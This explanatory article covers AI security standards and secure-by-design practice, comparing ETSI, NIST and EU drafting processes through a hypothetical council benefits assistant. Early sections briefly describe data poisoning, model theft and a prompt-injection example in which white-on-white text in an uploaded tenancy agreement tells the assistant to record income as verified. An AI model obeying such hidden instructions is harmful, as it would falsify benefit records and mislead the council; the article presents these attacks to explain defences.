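# Government-led AI assurance standards and secure-by-design practice: what a published standard can and cannot guarantee

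## What is an assurance standard, and what does secure by design mean?

An AI assurance standard is a published document, agreed through a recognised process, that sets requirements for how organisations build or run AI systems and so gives outsiders something to check them against. Engineers have worked with such documents for pipes, plugs and electrical appliances for generations. The ones for AI security are new, and governments have had a large hand in them. In the United States much of the drafting falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. In Europe the UK government took its draft to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, and the result was ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Its thirteen principles run from staff training to the disposal of old models. Under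 each principle come numbered provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. (The drafters may not write "must" at all, except in a quotation.)

Secure by design is a related idea with a separate history. It holds that the maker of a product should eliminate whole classes of weakness before the product ships, instead of leaving customers to patch it afterwards. People often confuse it with an assurance standard, which is a document rather than a property of a product. A company can therefore conform to a security standard and still ship a product that is not secure by design.

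### A council and its benefits assistant

A hypothetical local council handles claims for housing support and other benefits. It rents a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) from an AI company and builds an assistant on it. Residents upload payslips, tenancy agreements and letters. The assistant reads them, answers questions about the claim and can update the case record. The council has never seen the data the AI company used to train the model.

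In ETSI's terms, the AI company is a Developer because it created the model. The council is a System Operator, the party that deploys a system and keeps it running. One organisation can hold several roles, and the council is also a Developer because it put the assistant together.

Three attacks come up again and again in writing on AI security, and each could touch this assistant:

- Data poisoning: an attacker slips malicious data into a training set so that the model later misbehaves. The council would inherit the fault along with the rented model.
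- Prompt injection: an attacker writes text so that an AI system reading it treats it as an instruction. A tenancy agreement could carry a line in white type on a white page telling the assistant to record the claimant's income as verified.
- Model theft: an attacker copies a model, either by taking the file that holds it or by sending it so many queries that the answers suffice to rebuild it. The AI company bears most of that loss.

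ETSI's reasons for treating AI separately from other software include data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, where the injected instructions arrive inside a document or web page.

### Laws, standards and softer documents

The council's obligations under the document depend on who wrote it and what happens if the council ignores it.

- A law comes from a legislature, or from a regulator using powers that a legislature gave it, and breaking it brings penalties. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC’s of Conformity Assessment*, an introduction that NIST published, give the example of children's products in the United States: the safety regulator requires independent testing and has civil and criminal penalties to back the rule.
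- A standard comes from a recognised standards body, whose members approve it by consensus. Ignoring it breaks no law unless a law or a contract points to it. World trade rules draw the same line: under the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, compliance with a "technical regulation" is mandatory and compliance with a "standard" is not.
- A framework is a voluntary structure of goals and activities. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the best-known one for AI. It has no pass mark, so nobody can strictly fail it.
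- A code of practice usually comes from a government department and sets out what it expects of an industry. In the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), "shall" marks "a requirement for the voluntary Code", which sounds like a contradiction but isn't quite one. A company that skips a "shall" faces no penalty. It just can't honestly claim to follow the code.
- A guideline is advice, typically from a technical agency. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued one on secure AI development in November 2023, with the endorsement of 19 international partners. An organisation that ignores it loses whatever good the advice would have done.

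The labels are less dependable than they look in the list. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), which NIST published in July 2025, covers how people prove who they are online and uses the capitalised word "SHALL" throughout. Although its title calls it a guideline, it has statutory backing in government departments, because NIST wrote it under a statute that makes the agency responsible for minimum security requirements on federal systems. Private firms can choose whether to use it.

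A requirement's status can also change while its wording stays the same. The UK code and the European standard contain the same sentence requiring developers and operators to "analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems". That sentence was in a voluntary code in January 2025 and in a European Standard by December, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw anything that conflicted with the standard. The change did not by itself create a legal duty for any company, but it gave buyers and regulators across Europe a text they can cite.

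### Claim, evidence and argument

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim about a system. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as a set of ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is. Assurance consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose the council claims that no uploaded document can make the assistant change another resident's record. It has two pieces of evidence. Its staff uploaded 500 documents containing hidden instructions, and no other resident's record changed. The database settings also allow the assistant to write only to the open case.

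These two pieces of evidence support the claim through different arguments. The 500 uploads support it for attacks that resemble those 500, while the database settings also support it for attacks nobody has thought of yet, because the assistant cannot reach the other records whatever a hidden instruction makes the model attempt. That holds only if the assistant has no second route into the database, so a careful reader would ask about that next. The claim is also narrow, and would still hold if a resident planted an instruction to inflate his own entitlement.

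Carnahan and Phelps use a coffee pot to show how a standard can be too narrow. If a buyer wants to know whether the pot is electrically safe, a standard that covers only the cord and not the heating element can't establish that, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord. A statement that a product "meets the standard" is evidence for whatever the standard covers, and it takes a further argument to connect that evidence to what the buyer wanted to know.

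### Who checks, and who checks the checkers

Conformity assessment is any procedure that checks whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Carnahan and Phelps describe three steps. Someone gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit; someone reviews the evidence and decides whether it shows that the requirements are met; and someone then issues an attestation, which is a statement that they are met. A test report on its own is not an attestation, though sales material may well describe it as one.

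What the attestation is worth depends partly on who stands behind it.

In a first-party check, the supplier examines its own product. For example, an AI company tests its model and signs a declaration that the model conforms to the standard. This is normal where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with a bad product after its release.

In a second-party check, someone with an interest in the system as a user examines it. The council might send the AI company a questionnaire, or have its own security staff attack a trial version. These checks seem to be becoming more common. According to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, a note from the British technology industry body techUK, procurement teams are starting to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation, and most organisations buy their AI instead of building it.

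In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of both the supplier and the user. An attestation is a written statement that requirements were met, within a stated scope and at a stated time. It counts as certification only when a third party issues it.

Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body or laboratory is competent to do its checks. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, assesses the bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. If the AI company shows the council a certificate from one of these bodies, UKAS has assessed the certifier and the certifier has assessed the company's management system, but neither has examined the council's assistant.

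The chain of assurance ends with accreditation bodies, which have their own standard to meet. Carnahan and Phelps explain that these bodies attest to meeting it themselves. Accreditors in different countries also assess one another, which adds some outside pressure, but the top of the hierarchy still rests on a first-party declaration.

### Requirements on process, product and outcome

Two certificates can look alike and mean quite different things, because requirements come in different kinds.

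A process requirement obliges an organisation to carry out an activity. ETSI requires developers and operators to analyse threats to their systems, and recommends that they keep the resulting threat model under review and include attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning. (Threat modelling means working out, during design and development, who might attack a system and how, and then dealing with it.)

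A product requirement specifies a feature of the product itself. For example, Temoshok and colleagues define three levels of login strength, and the middle level requires proof of two distinct factors, such as a password and a physical key.

An outcome requirement sets a level of performance and leaves the means open. The same NIST document has one for fingerprint readers and face recognition, which an impostor may try to fool with a fake finger or a photograph. Testing should show that the system accepts fewer than 7% of such attempts. The word "should" makes this a recommendation, but it cites a published test method, and a laboratory could run the test and report the rate.

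For the council's assistant, the three might look like this:

| Requirement on | Example | What a checker examines | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The council writes a threat model that covers uploaded documents | The threat model, its date, who approved it | The threat model names prompt injection and nobody acts on it |
| Product | Caseworkers need two factors to log in | The login system | The attacker uses the upload page, not the login |
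| Outcome | Fewer than a stated share of hidden instructions alter a record | Results from a set of trial attacks | An attack unlike any in the set succeeds |

Older engineering practice clearly prefers standards that specify performance rather than design. Carnahan and Phelps recommend this wherever possible, using a water pipe as an example. A design standard might require copper of a given gauge and diameter, which would rule out a better pipe made of stainless steel. A performance standard would specify the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, and let manufacturers choose the material.

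Most published documents on AI security mainly set requirements for process. Most of ETSI's provisions concern training courses, risk assessments, inventories, audit trails and recovery plans. A few apply to the product itself. For example, developers must publish cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that recipients can confirm they have the genuine model. Another provision obliges developers and operators to ensure that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks". This resembles an outcome requirement, but it specifies no attacks, test or acceptable failure rate, so two competent checkers could disagree about whether the council's assistant passes. Operators also have some discretion over which safeguards to use, because they may weigh the cost against their own tolerance for risk.

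*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) is an exception because it sets a pass mark. The Chinese standard, in effect since 1 November 2025, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks, which range from incitement to subvert state power to the disclosure of trade secrets. The suggested method draws on a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The pass mark covers content far more than security, so a model could meet it and still obey an instruction hidden in a document such as a payslip.

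Other documents probably contain so few numbers partly because nobody has settled what to measure. The UK government acknowledged in 2025 that technical standards for AI were still developing and that best practice for assuring AI systems was still emerging. Temoshok and colleagues set error rates for biometrics in particular, and they note that biometric comparison is probabilistic, since a face matches only to a degree, whereas other login factors, such as passwords, are deterministic. A language model is much more like the face than the password, so a statistical limit makes sense for it, but the documents written for language models mostly don't set one.

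### Secure by design and secure by default

The phrase "secure by design" entered its current official use in 2023. That February, Jen Easterly, then director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argued in a speech at Carnegie Mellon University that insecure products had become normal and that users bore the burden of coping with them, as SecurityWeek reported. On 13 April, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and partners in six other countries turned the argument into guidance, CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023). In October, NSA (2023) announced an expanded version with the same themes. Wheeler (2023), in *Secure by Design*, gives its length as 36 pages, up from 14.

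The agencies defined a secure-by-design product as one whose maker builds it to protect "reasonably" against attackers gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. The maker treats customers' security as a business goal before development starts, rather than adding it later. The agencies thought this was feasible because a large share of vulnerabilities come from a fairly small set of root causes. One is software that inserts a user's text directly into a database command, which lets an attacker enter commands of their own. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's text separate. The maker can then fix the cause once, so customers don't have to deal with each instance of it.

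A product is secure by default if it arrives with the important protections already on, at no extra charge, and the customer has to make a deliberate choice to weaken them. CISA and its partners compared this to seatbelts, which come with every new car. Suppose a software firm sold benefits assistants to councils. Building the assistant so that it could never write to any case but the open one would be security by design. Giving it the ability to write to case records, but shipping it with that function off and logging on, would be security by default, and a hurried administrator could change those settings in a minute.

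None of this was a standard. The agencies "encourage" and "urge" throughout, and they give no test for deciding which products qualify. They also concede that secure-by-design products "will continue to suffer vulnerabilities".

Drafters of AI standards have since taken up the phrase, but its meaning has shifted. For ETSI, "secure design" is the first of five phases in a system's life, and much of what that phase requires is activity, such as training, assessments and threat modelling. Some of the burden has also moved away from the developer, which must tell the operator about any threat it can't resolve. The operator must then tell the users. If the AI company cannot stop its model from following hidden instructions, it can still conform by warning the council, which must then warn its caseworkers and residents. That may be the honest course when no fix exists, but it leaves the customer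 with much of the risk that the 2023 guidance was meant to place on the maker.

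## How does a government body draft an AI security standard?

Governments draft AI security standards in different ways. NIST writes its own documents, takes public comments on the drafts and decides which to accept. The UK government wrote a voluntary code and then took it to ETSI, whose members turned it into a standard. The European Union relies on two private standards bodies to supply the technical detail behind its AI Act.

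### NIST: draft, comment, revise

NIST does not certify AI products, and it cannot order a private company to follow its guidance. Its influence depends largely on people finding its documents useful, which is one reason it consults so much. A typical project starts with a concept paper and a workshop. NIST then publishes a draft and takes written comments from anyone for a month or two. It revises the draft, sometimes more than once, without holding a vote.

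Congress asked NIST for the AI Risk Management Framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. NIST issued a request for information that July and a concept paper in December. It published drafts in March and August 2022 and released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, by which time more than 240 organisations had contributed.

NIST's current security projects are less far along. (It has finished some narrower documents, including a 2024 guide to developing generative AI securely and a 2025 catalogue of attacks.)

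The broadest of them is the Cyber AI Profile. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, an older guide for organisations of every kind, to three jobs: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, on 16 December, after a first workshop earlier that year. Two of its nine authors work at NIST and seven at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Comments closed on 30 January 2026.

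NIST held a second workshop in January 2026 and three online working sessions in April and May. On 3 August it published reports on both workshops. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) covers the first. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) covers the January meeting, where themes included the stability of the profile over time and the need for consistent terms. In November, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". A company that wants to follow the profile in December 2026 therefore has to work from a preliminary draft that is almost a year old. It may also have to wait through another round of drafting, since the January workshop's report refers to a "next draft" and not to a final version.

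An engineer would probably get more from another NIST project, the control overlays. Special Publication 800-53 is a long catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must draw on. An overlay is a selection of the controls that matter for one type of system, adapted to that system. NIST published a concept paper on 14 August 2025 with five proposed use cases. The council's benefits assistant would fall under the one for assistants built on language models, but NIST began with predictive AI (systems that score or classify). It released an annotated outline for that case on 8 January 2026 and asked for feedback by 13 February. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed no public draft for any of the five when NIST last updated it on 20 October.

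The newest project concerns agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf with some independence. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) dates from 17 February and belongs to the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST plans to write voluntary guidelines that industry can build standards on, to support open protocols, and to research how an agent can prove its identity. It first asked for comments on agent security, due on 9 March, and on a concept paper about identity and authorisation, due on 2 April. The launch material includes no draft standard.

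### Zero drafts

Everything so far is guidance, and NIST can turn it into a consensus standard only if a standards body agrees to write one. In the United States, private organisations write most voluntary standards, and federal agencies take part as one interested party among many.

NIST began a pilot in March 2025 to speed up the drafting of AI standards. People it consulted had repeatedly said that these standards need to appear quickly but also need input from many kinds of people who don't normally sit on standards committees, and it is hard to do both. In the pilot, NIST does much of the consulting and drafting before a committee starts. It asks the public which topics matter, publishes a concept paper on each topic it selects, and writes an initial draft. After further rounds of comment, it submits the result, which it calls a "zero draft", to a standards body as a proposal.

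The pilot covers two topics, one of which is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In July 2025 NIST published an outline for a general TEVV framework in which each organisation sets its own requirements and objectives, and a year later it still listed only the outline. The planned draft will not focus on specific test methods. That probably makes it easier to agree on, but it will be of limited help to a laboratory that wants to know how many hidden instructions to try on the council's assistant.

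The other topic is the documentation that the maker of a model or dataset should publish about it. NIST released a full draft in July 2026, with templates listing the fields that such a document should or could contain. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private body that coordinates US standards work, noted in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) that the templates could help organisations too small to devise their own. Comments closed on 16 September, and NIST described the next revision as "possibly final".

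Calling a zero draft "final" means only that NIST has finished with it. NIST warns that zero drafts "ultimately will be NIST proposals" and that the text "will likely still change" if standards bodies take them up. If a buyer copies the documentation template into a contract today, the eventual standard may require something different.

The pilot makes it easier to take part, because sending an email or joining a listening session takes much less effort than sitting on a committee for years. But this early input comes before the committee stage, when the text is settled. A small charity could get a sentence into the zero draft, and a committee it lacks the resources to join could then remove it.

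The gain in speed is also unproven. NIST took sixteen months from the start of the pilot to produce its first full draft, and the formal process had not yet begun. The pilot will save time only if the committee then moves much faster than usual.

### From a British code to a European Standard

The UK government started from the 2023 guidelines of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) when it drafted its AI security code. A risk assessment, literature reviews and a survey of organisations followed, according to the slides in NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. On 15 May 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology opened a call for views on a draft code. It proposed to publish the code as a voluntary document and then use it as the basis for a global standard.

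The consultation ran until 9 August, with twelve workshops and 123 written responses. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that, of the 116 people and organisations that answered the question, 80% agreed with the two-part plan and 11% opposed it. These figures show support for the plan more than for the wording. Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory at once.

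Support was much weaker on whether the draft gave enough detail. Of 107 respondents, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% didn't know. Even among those who said yes and explained their answer, the most common request was for more detail. In its reply, the government referred to "a majority" who found the detail sufficient, but 45% is only the largest group. The government declined to add sub-provisions to the draft, partly because it "did not want to make it prescriptive". Instead it paid the IT company Kainos to produce an implementation guide. The guide helps small firms that want to know what to do, but it puts the detail in a companion document and leaves the requirements general.

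Other comments did change the text. Respondents pointed out that "data controller" already has a meaning in data protection law, so the government replaced it with "data custodian". It widened "Developer" to include organisations that adapt someone else's model. It also added a thirteenth principle, on what happens to models and data at the end of their life.

The government published the code on 31 January 2025 and took it to ETSI. Some respondents had wanted the government to work through other standards bodies. The government replied that ETSI gives industry a key role, publishes its standards free of charge and usually works fast.

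ETSI published the text as a technical specification in April 2025, less than three months after the code. A specification needs approval only from the responsible ETSI committee, while a European Standard also needs a public enquiry and a vote by national standards bodies. ETSI had completed both by 8 December 2025. ETSI (2026) announced the standard on 14 January. According to NCSC, the upgrade was partly intended to align with the EU AI Act.

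ETSI could move this fast largely because it started with a nearly complete text. The government had said from the outset that it meant to keep the wording of the code and the standard aligned, so those who answered the original call for views had a lot of influence. Among the organisations that gave a location, 54% were in the UK, 26% in North America and only 7% in the rest of Europe, where the standard now also applies. The national vote partly corrects for this, but a finished draft is usually harder to change than an early one.

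### The EU's request and its delays

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write the standards for the AI Act. The two organisations had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its request in 2023, before the Act had passed, and an amended version in 2025. The standards are to cover the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen applicants. Once the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

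In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that seven of its officials had registered as observers in JTC 21. It said they explain the law and comment on drafts, but don't write any of the text and have no vote.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts together. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. The Commission had also concluded that the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, would not meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system, because its meaning of "risk" differs too much from the Act's. Roughly, the ISO standard deals with risks to an organisation's objectives and the Act with harm to people. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard.

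The work fell badly behind. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) reported that in March 2025 the committee issued a paper advising experts on how to cope with stress from heavy workloads. In October, CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures, set out in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote that normally follows, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version. The target was the last quarter of 2026. At a committee meeting in November, the Commission was still pressing for the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

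The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The German standards body, DIN (2026), listed a draft of the later cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, as open for public enquiry until 15 July. DIN sells the draft from €149.80, while ETSI's standard is free to download.

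By then, the delay in standards had helped change the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes a heavier-than-expected compliance burden to late standards and late preparations by national authorities. The amendment postpones the obligations for high-risk systems and came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For standalone high-risk systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to an updated timeline from the compliance vendor Lumenova AI (2025).

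The AI Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to do so at that stage and might fill the gaps with guidance. It valued the agreement a committee can reach among industry and other groups.

### What consensus buys and what it costs

The routes have taken very different amounts of time:

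| Document | Starting point | Position in late 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Request for information, July 2021 | Final since January 2023 | 18 months |
| EN 304 223, AI security (UK and ETSI) | Call for views, May 2024 | European Standard since December 2025 | 19 months |
| EN 18286, quality management (EU) | Commission's request, 2023 | Published July 2026 | About 3 years |
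| NIST control overlays | Concept paper, August 2025 | No public draft listed in October 2026 | 14 months so far |
| NIST documentation zero draft | Start of pilot, March 2025 | Comments closed September 2026 | 18 months so far |

The comparison is somewhat unfair because these documents serve different purposes. Nobody had to vote on NIST's framework, and ETSI's committee received a nearly finished text. EN 18286 had to satisfy a committee and meet the requirements of a statute. Companies will also rely on it in dealings with regulators, so they had more reason to argue over each clause.

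Involving outsiders takes time, but it gives drafters knowledge they lack and some assurance that people will use the standard. As a small example, outsiders caught the confusion over "data controller". Acceptance matters more when a standard is voluntary, because there is no penalty for ignoring it. Firms that helped write a requirement have presumably checked that they can meet it.

That same check can weaken the requirement. Committee members can usually agree that systems should resist attack, but a stated failure rate is harder to agree on because it would show some members that their products fail. The need for consensus probably does not fully explain the vague wording, since the UK government chose to avoid prescription before ETSI's members had any say. The Commission has tried to make standards more precise. Its reviewers use a checklist under which a standard should leave no room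 for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence. Much of ETSI's text, such as the parts on training courses and risk assessments, would probably not meet those criteria, though ETSI did not write it for that review.

### Who takes part

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the EU was making its AI standards. It called the process "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working papers to the public. It argued that the EU's highest court treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, so the public should be able to see who writes them.

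The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also disputed the claim that industry dominates the process. In a survey that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

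That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The survey results are behind a login, the Commission says it holds no official statistics, and the membership list doesn't show who employs each expert. The complainant wanted to know whether the "independents" included consultants with corporate clients, and they could. A headcount also can't show who drafts the text or who can afford to attend every meeting. The complaint may overstate the case, but neither side has published data that would settle it.

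Groups outside industry have a real part in the work. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers, and the EU pays for much of their standards work. The consumer body, ANEC, receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, for all subjects, not only AI. The small-business organisation leads the working group that produced EN 18286. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, ANEC says it contributed to that standard from the beginning.

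However, their formal powers are limited. Slides from CEN-CENELEC (2026) show that the four can send experts to working groups but sit on technical committees only as observers. They can comment during the public enquiry and again during the formal vote. Under the 2025 shortcut, they lose the second opportunity whenever CEN and CENELEC skip the vote. CEN and CENELEC respond that they consulted the four organisations on the measure, that the enquiry stays open to everyone, and that the arrangement is temporary. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the EESC, an EU advisory committee, has since asked for more funding and simpler access for small firms, unions and civil society.

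The European Ombudsman noted when opening the inquiry that the Commission had told the complainant that data protection and copyright prevented wider sharing of the minutes. The Commission later added that a draft is not part of EU law until the Official Journal cites it. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, credited the Commission with a constructive response but wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that "important issues remain to be addressed". She pointed out that the court had ruled only on finished standards, not on minutes or lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case page for the reply by the European Commission (2026).

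### When a president renames the subject

The president, like companies, can influence a drafting body such as NIST, which is part of the executive branch. In September 2026, the president ordered a change in the name agencies use for the technology. The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order applies to websites, reports and policy documents, but not to statutes or existing documents.

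The order defines SI using federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, so the term covers the same systems as before (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That may change, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

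NIST complied within weeks. On 20 October it renamed the overlays project from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" to "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems". It did not change documents it had already issued, so its web pages and documents now use different terms, although participants at the January workshop had asked for consistent ones. The overlays page lists a use case called "Using and Fine-Tuning Predictive SI" but offers an outline about predictive AI for download, and the page for the Cyber SI Profile offers a draft called the Cyber AI Profile.

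So far only the names seem to have changed. NIST has announced no change to the planned controls, and an engineer following the January outline would do the same work under either title. But the new names came without a concept paper, a workshop or a comment period. Political direction can also affect the content. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove certain topics from the AI Risk Management Framework.

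The order does not bind ETSI, CEN-CENELEC or private American standards bodies. The law firm Wiley warned in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that federal terms could diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes. California's governor has already ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". NIST's next revision of the documentation zero draft will presumably use "SI", and the standards body that takes up the draft will presumably change the term back to "AI".

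## What do the current documents ask developers and operators to do?

In December 2026, a council looking for official advice on securing its benefits assistant would find five main documents. ETSI has finished its European Standard, EN 304 223. NIST has finished a guide to secure development and has two more documents in draft. The fifth is guidance on AI agents from six security agencies. The five documents overlap in much of their content, but of the finished ones, only the European Standard consists of numbered requirements that an organisation can claim to have met.

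### ETSI's thirteen principles

ETSI groups its thirteen principles into five phases of a system's life and divides them into 72 numbered provisions, of which 45 use only "shall", 23 use only "should", and four use both. For nearly every principle, ETSI also names the parties mainly responsible. Besides developers and system operators, these include data custodians, who control permissions for a system's data and look after the data's integrity. In the council, the data custodian would probably be the team that manages benefits records.

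| Phase | Principle | Falls mainly on | Shall | Should | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Staff awareness of AI threats | Operators, developers, data custodians | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Design | 2. Designing for security | Operators, developers | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluating threats, managing risks | Developers, operators | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Human responsibility | Developers, operators | 1 | 4 | 0 |
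| Development | 5. Tracking and protecting assets | Developers, operators, data custodians | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Development | 6. Securing infrastructure | Developers, operators | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Development | 7. Securing the supply chain | Developers, operators, data custodians | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Documenting data, models and prompts | Developers | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Development | 9. Testing and evaluation | Developers, operators | 2 | 4 | 0 |
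| Deployment | 10. Communicating with users | No party named; mostly operators in practice | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates and patches | Developers, operators | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitoring behaviour | Developers, operators | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| End of life | 13. Disposing of data and models | Developers, operators | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | | 45 | 23 | 4 |

Design and development account for 57 of the 72 provisions. Under the design provisions, an organisation must require all its staff, including the council's receptionists, to keep up with AI-related threats. Before building the assistant, the council must document the problem it wants to solve, the security risks and its plans for reducing them. It may give the assistant only the permissions on other systems that the assistant needs to work. It must also carry out due diligence on the AI company, but it only "should" ensure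 that the company follows the standard, so the council can conform even if the company supplying its model does not.

In the development phase, developers and operators must keep an inventory of their assets, publish a policy for people who want to report vulnerabilities, and test their incident response plans. A developer that lets outsiders query its model must defend against attacks through that channel, for example by limiting the rate of queries, which slows model theft. It must keep non-public training data inside dedicated environments, and record where public training data came from and how it used them. ETSI concedes that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training "(if at all)", so these records mostly help a developer trace an attack that has already succeeded.

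Once the assistant is live, the council has to tell its users how it stores and uses their data, where the system is likely to fail, and when a security update matters to them. It should also help users and "affected entities" during an incident. ETSI defines affected entities as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. This is presumably meant to cover indirect effects, but taken literally it covers nearly everyone. When the council retires the assistant, it must involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

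The split between "shall" and "should" has a rough pattern. Many requirements oblige an organisation to do something that leaves a record, while the matching recommendation concerns the use it makes of that record:

- Operators must log system and user actions. They should analyse the logs.
- Developers must put every system they release through a security assessment. They should share the findings with operators, and both parties should use independent security testers.
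- Developers must document their system's design. They should make the documents available to operators.
- Operators must adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI. They should make sure they can restore a known good state.

The pattern has exceptions, such as the duties to restrict permissions and delete data. ETSI doesn't explain the split between requirements and recommendations. Cost and commercial secrecy may account for some of it, since independent testers are expensive and test findings can embarrass the developer. But the split is awkward for an assistant that is already running, because maintenance is the only phase in which recommendations outnumber requirements.

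### Priorities, controls and tasks from NIST

In the Cyber AI Profile, Megas and colleagues assign priorities to the 106 outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework under three headings. Each outcome describes a state that an organisation wants to reach, and the profile adds no requirements of its own. For the council, the "Secure" heading would cover protecting the assistant, "Defend" any AI tool its security staff use to sift alerts, and "Thwart" attackers who use AI, perhaps to write convincing emails to caseworkers.

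An outcome can have different priorities under the three headings. For example, one outcome is that an organisation understands and communicates which outcomes, capabilities and services it depends on. Megas and colleagues give this priority 1 (high) under Secure, 2 (moderate) under Defend and 3 (foundational) under Thwart. Under Secure, they want organisations to identify which business outcomes rely on AI and tell the relevant teams. The council would have to work out, say, whether anyone could still process claims if it switched the assistant off for a week. Where Megas and colleagues found nothing specific to AI, they wrote that "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

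Megas and colleagues call the ranking "a subjective exercise" and expect organisations to change it to suit their circumstances. They also warn that "foundational" does not mean low priority. This makes the Profile useful for deciding what to do first, but it also means that an organisation can almost never be said to have failed it.

The draft Profile is less clear than the European Standard about who should do each job. According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in May, the draft drew more than 1,400 comments, a significant number of them about the roles of developers, deployers and users. NIST preferred to attach representative roles to each outcome, so that an organisation could show an auditor that someone is responsible for it. However, NIST also noted that job titles vary so much that fixed roles could make the Profile harder to use and imply a rigidity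 it didn't intend. Commenters also disagreed about an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models, datasets and other parts inside a system. Some wanted it for tracing where components came from, while others thought the standards and tools were too immature. NIST leaned towards defining a minimum set of fields, including system prompts, fine-tuning data and the model's known limitations.

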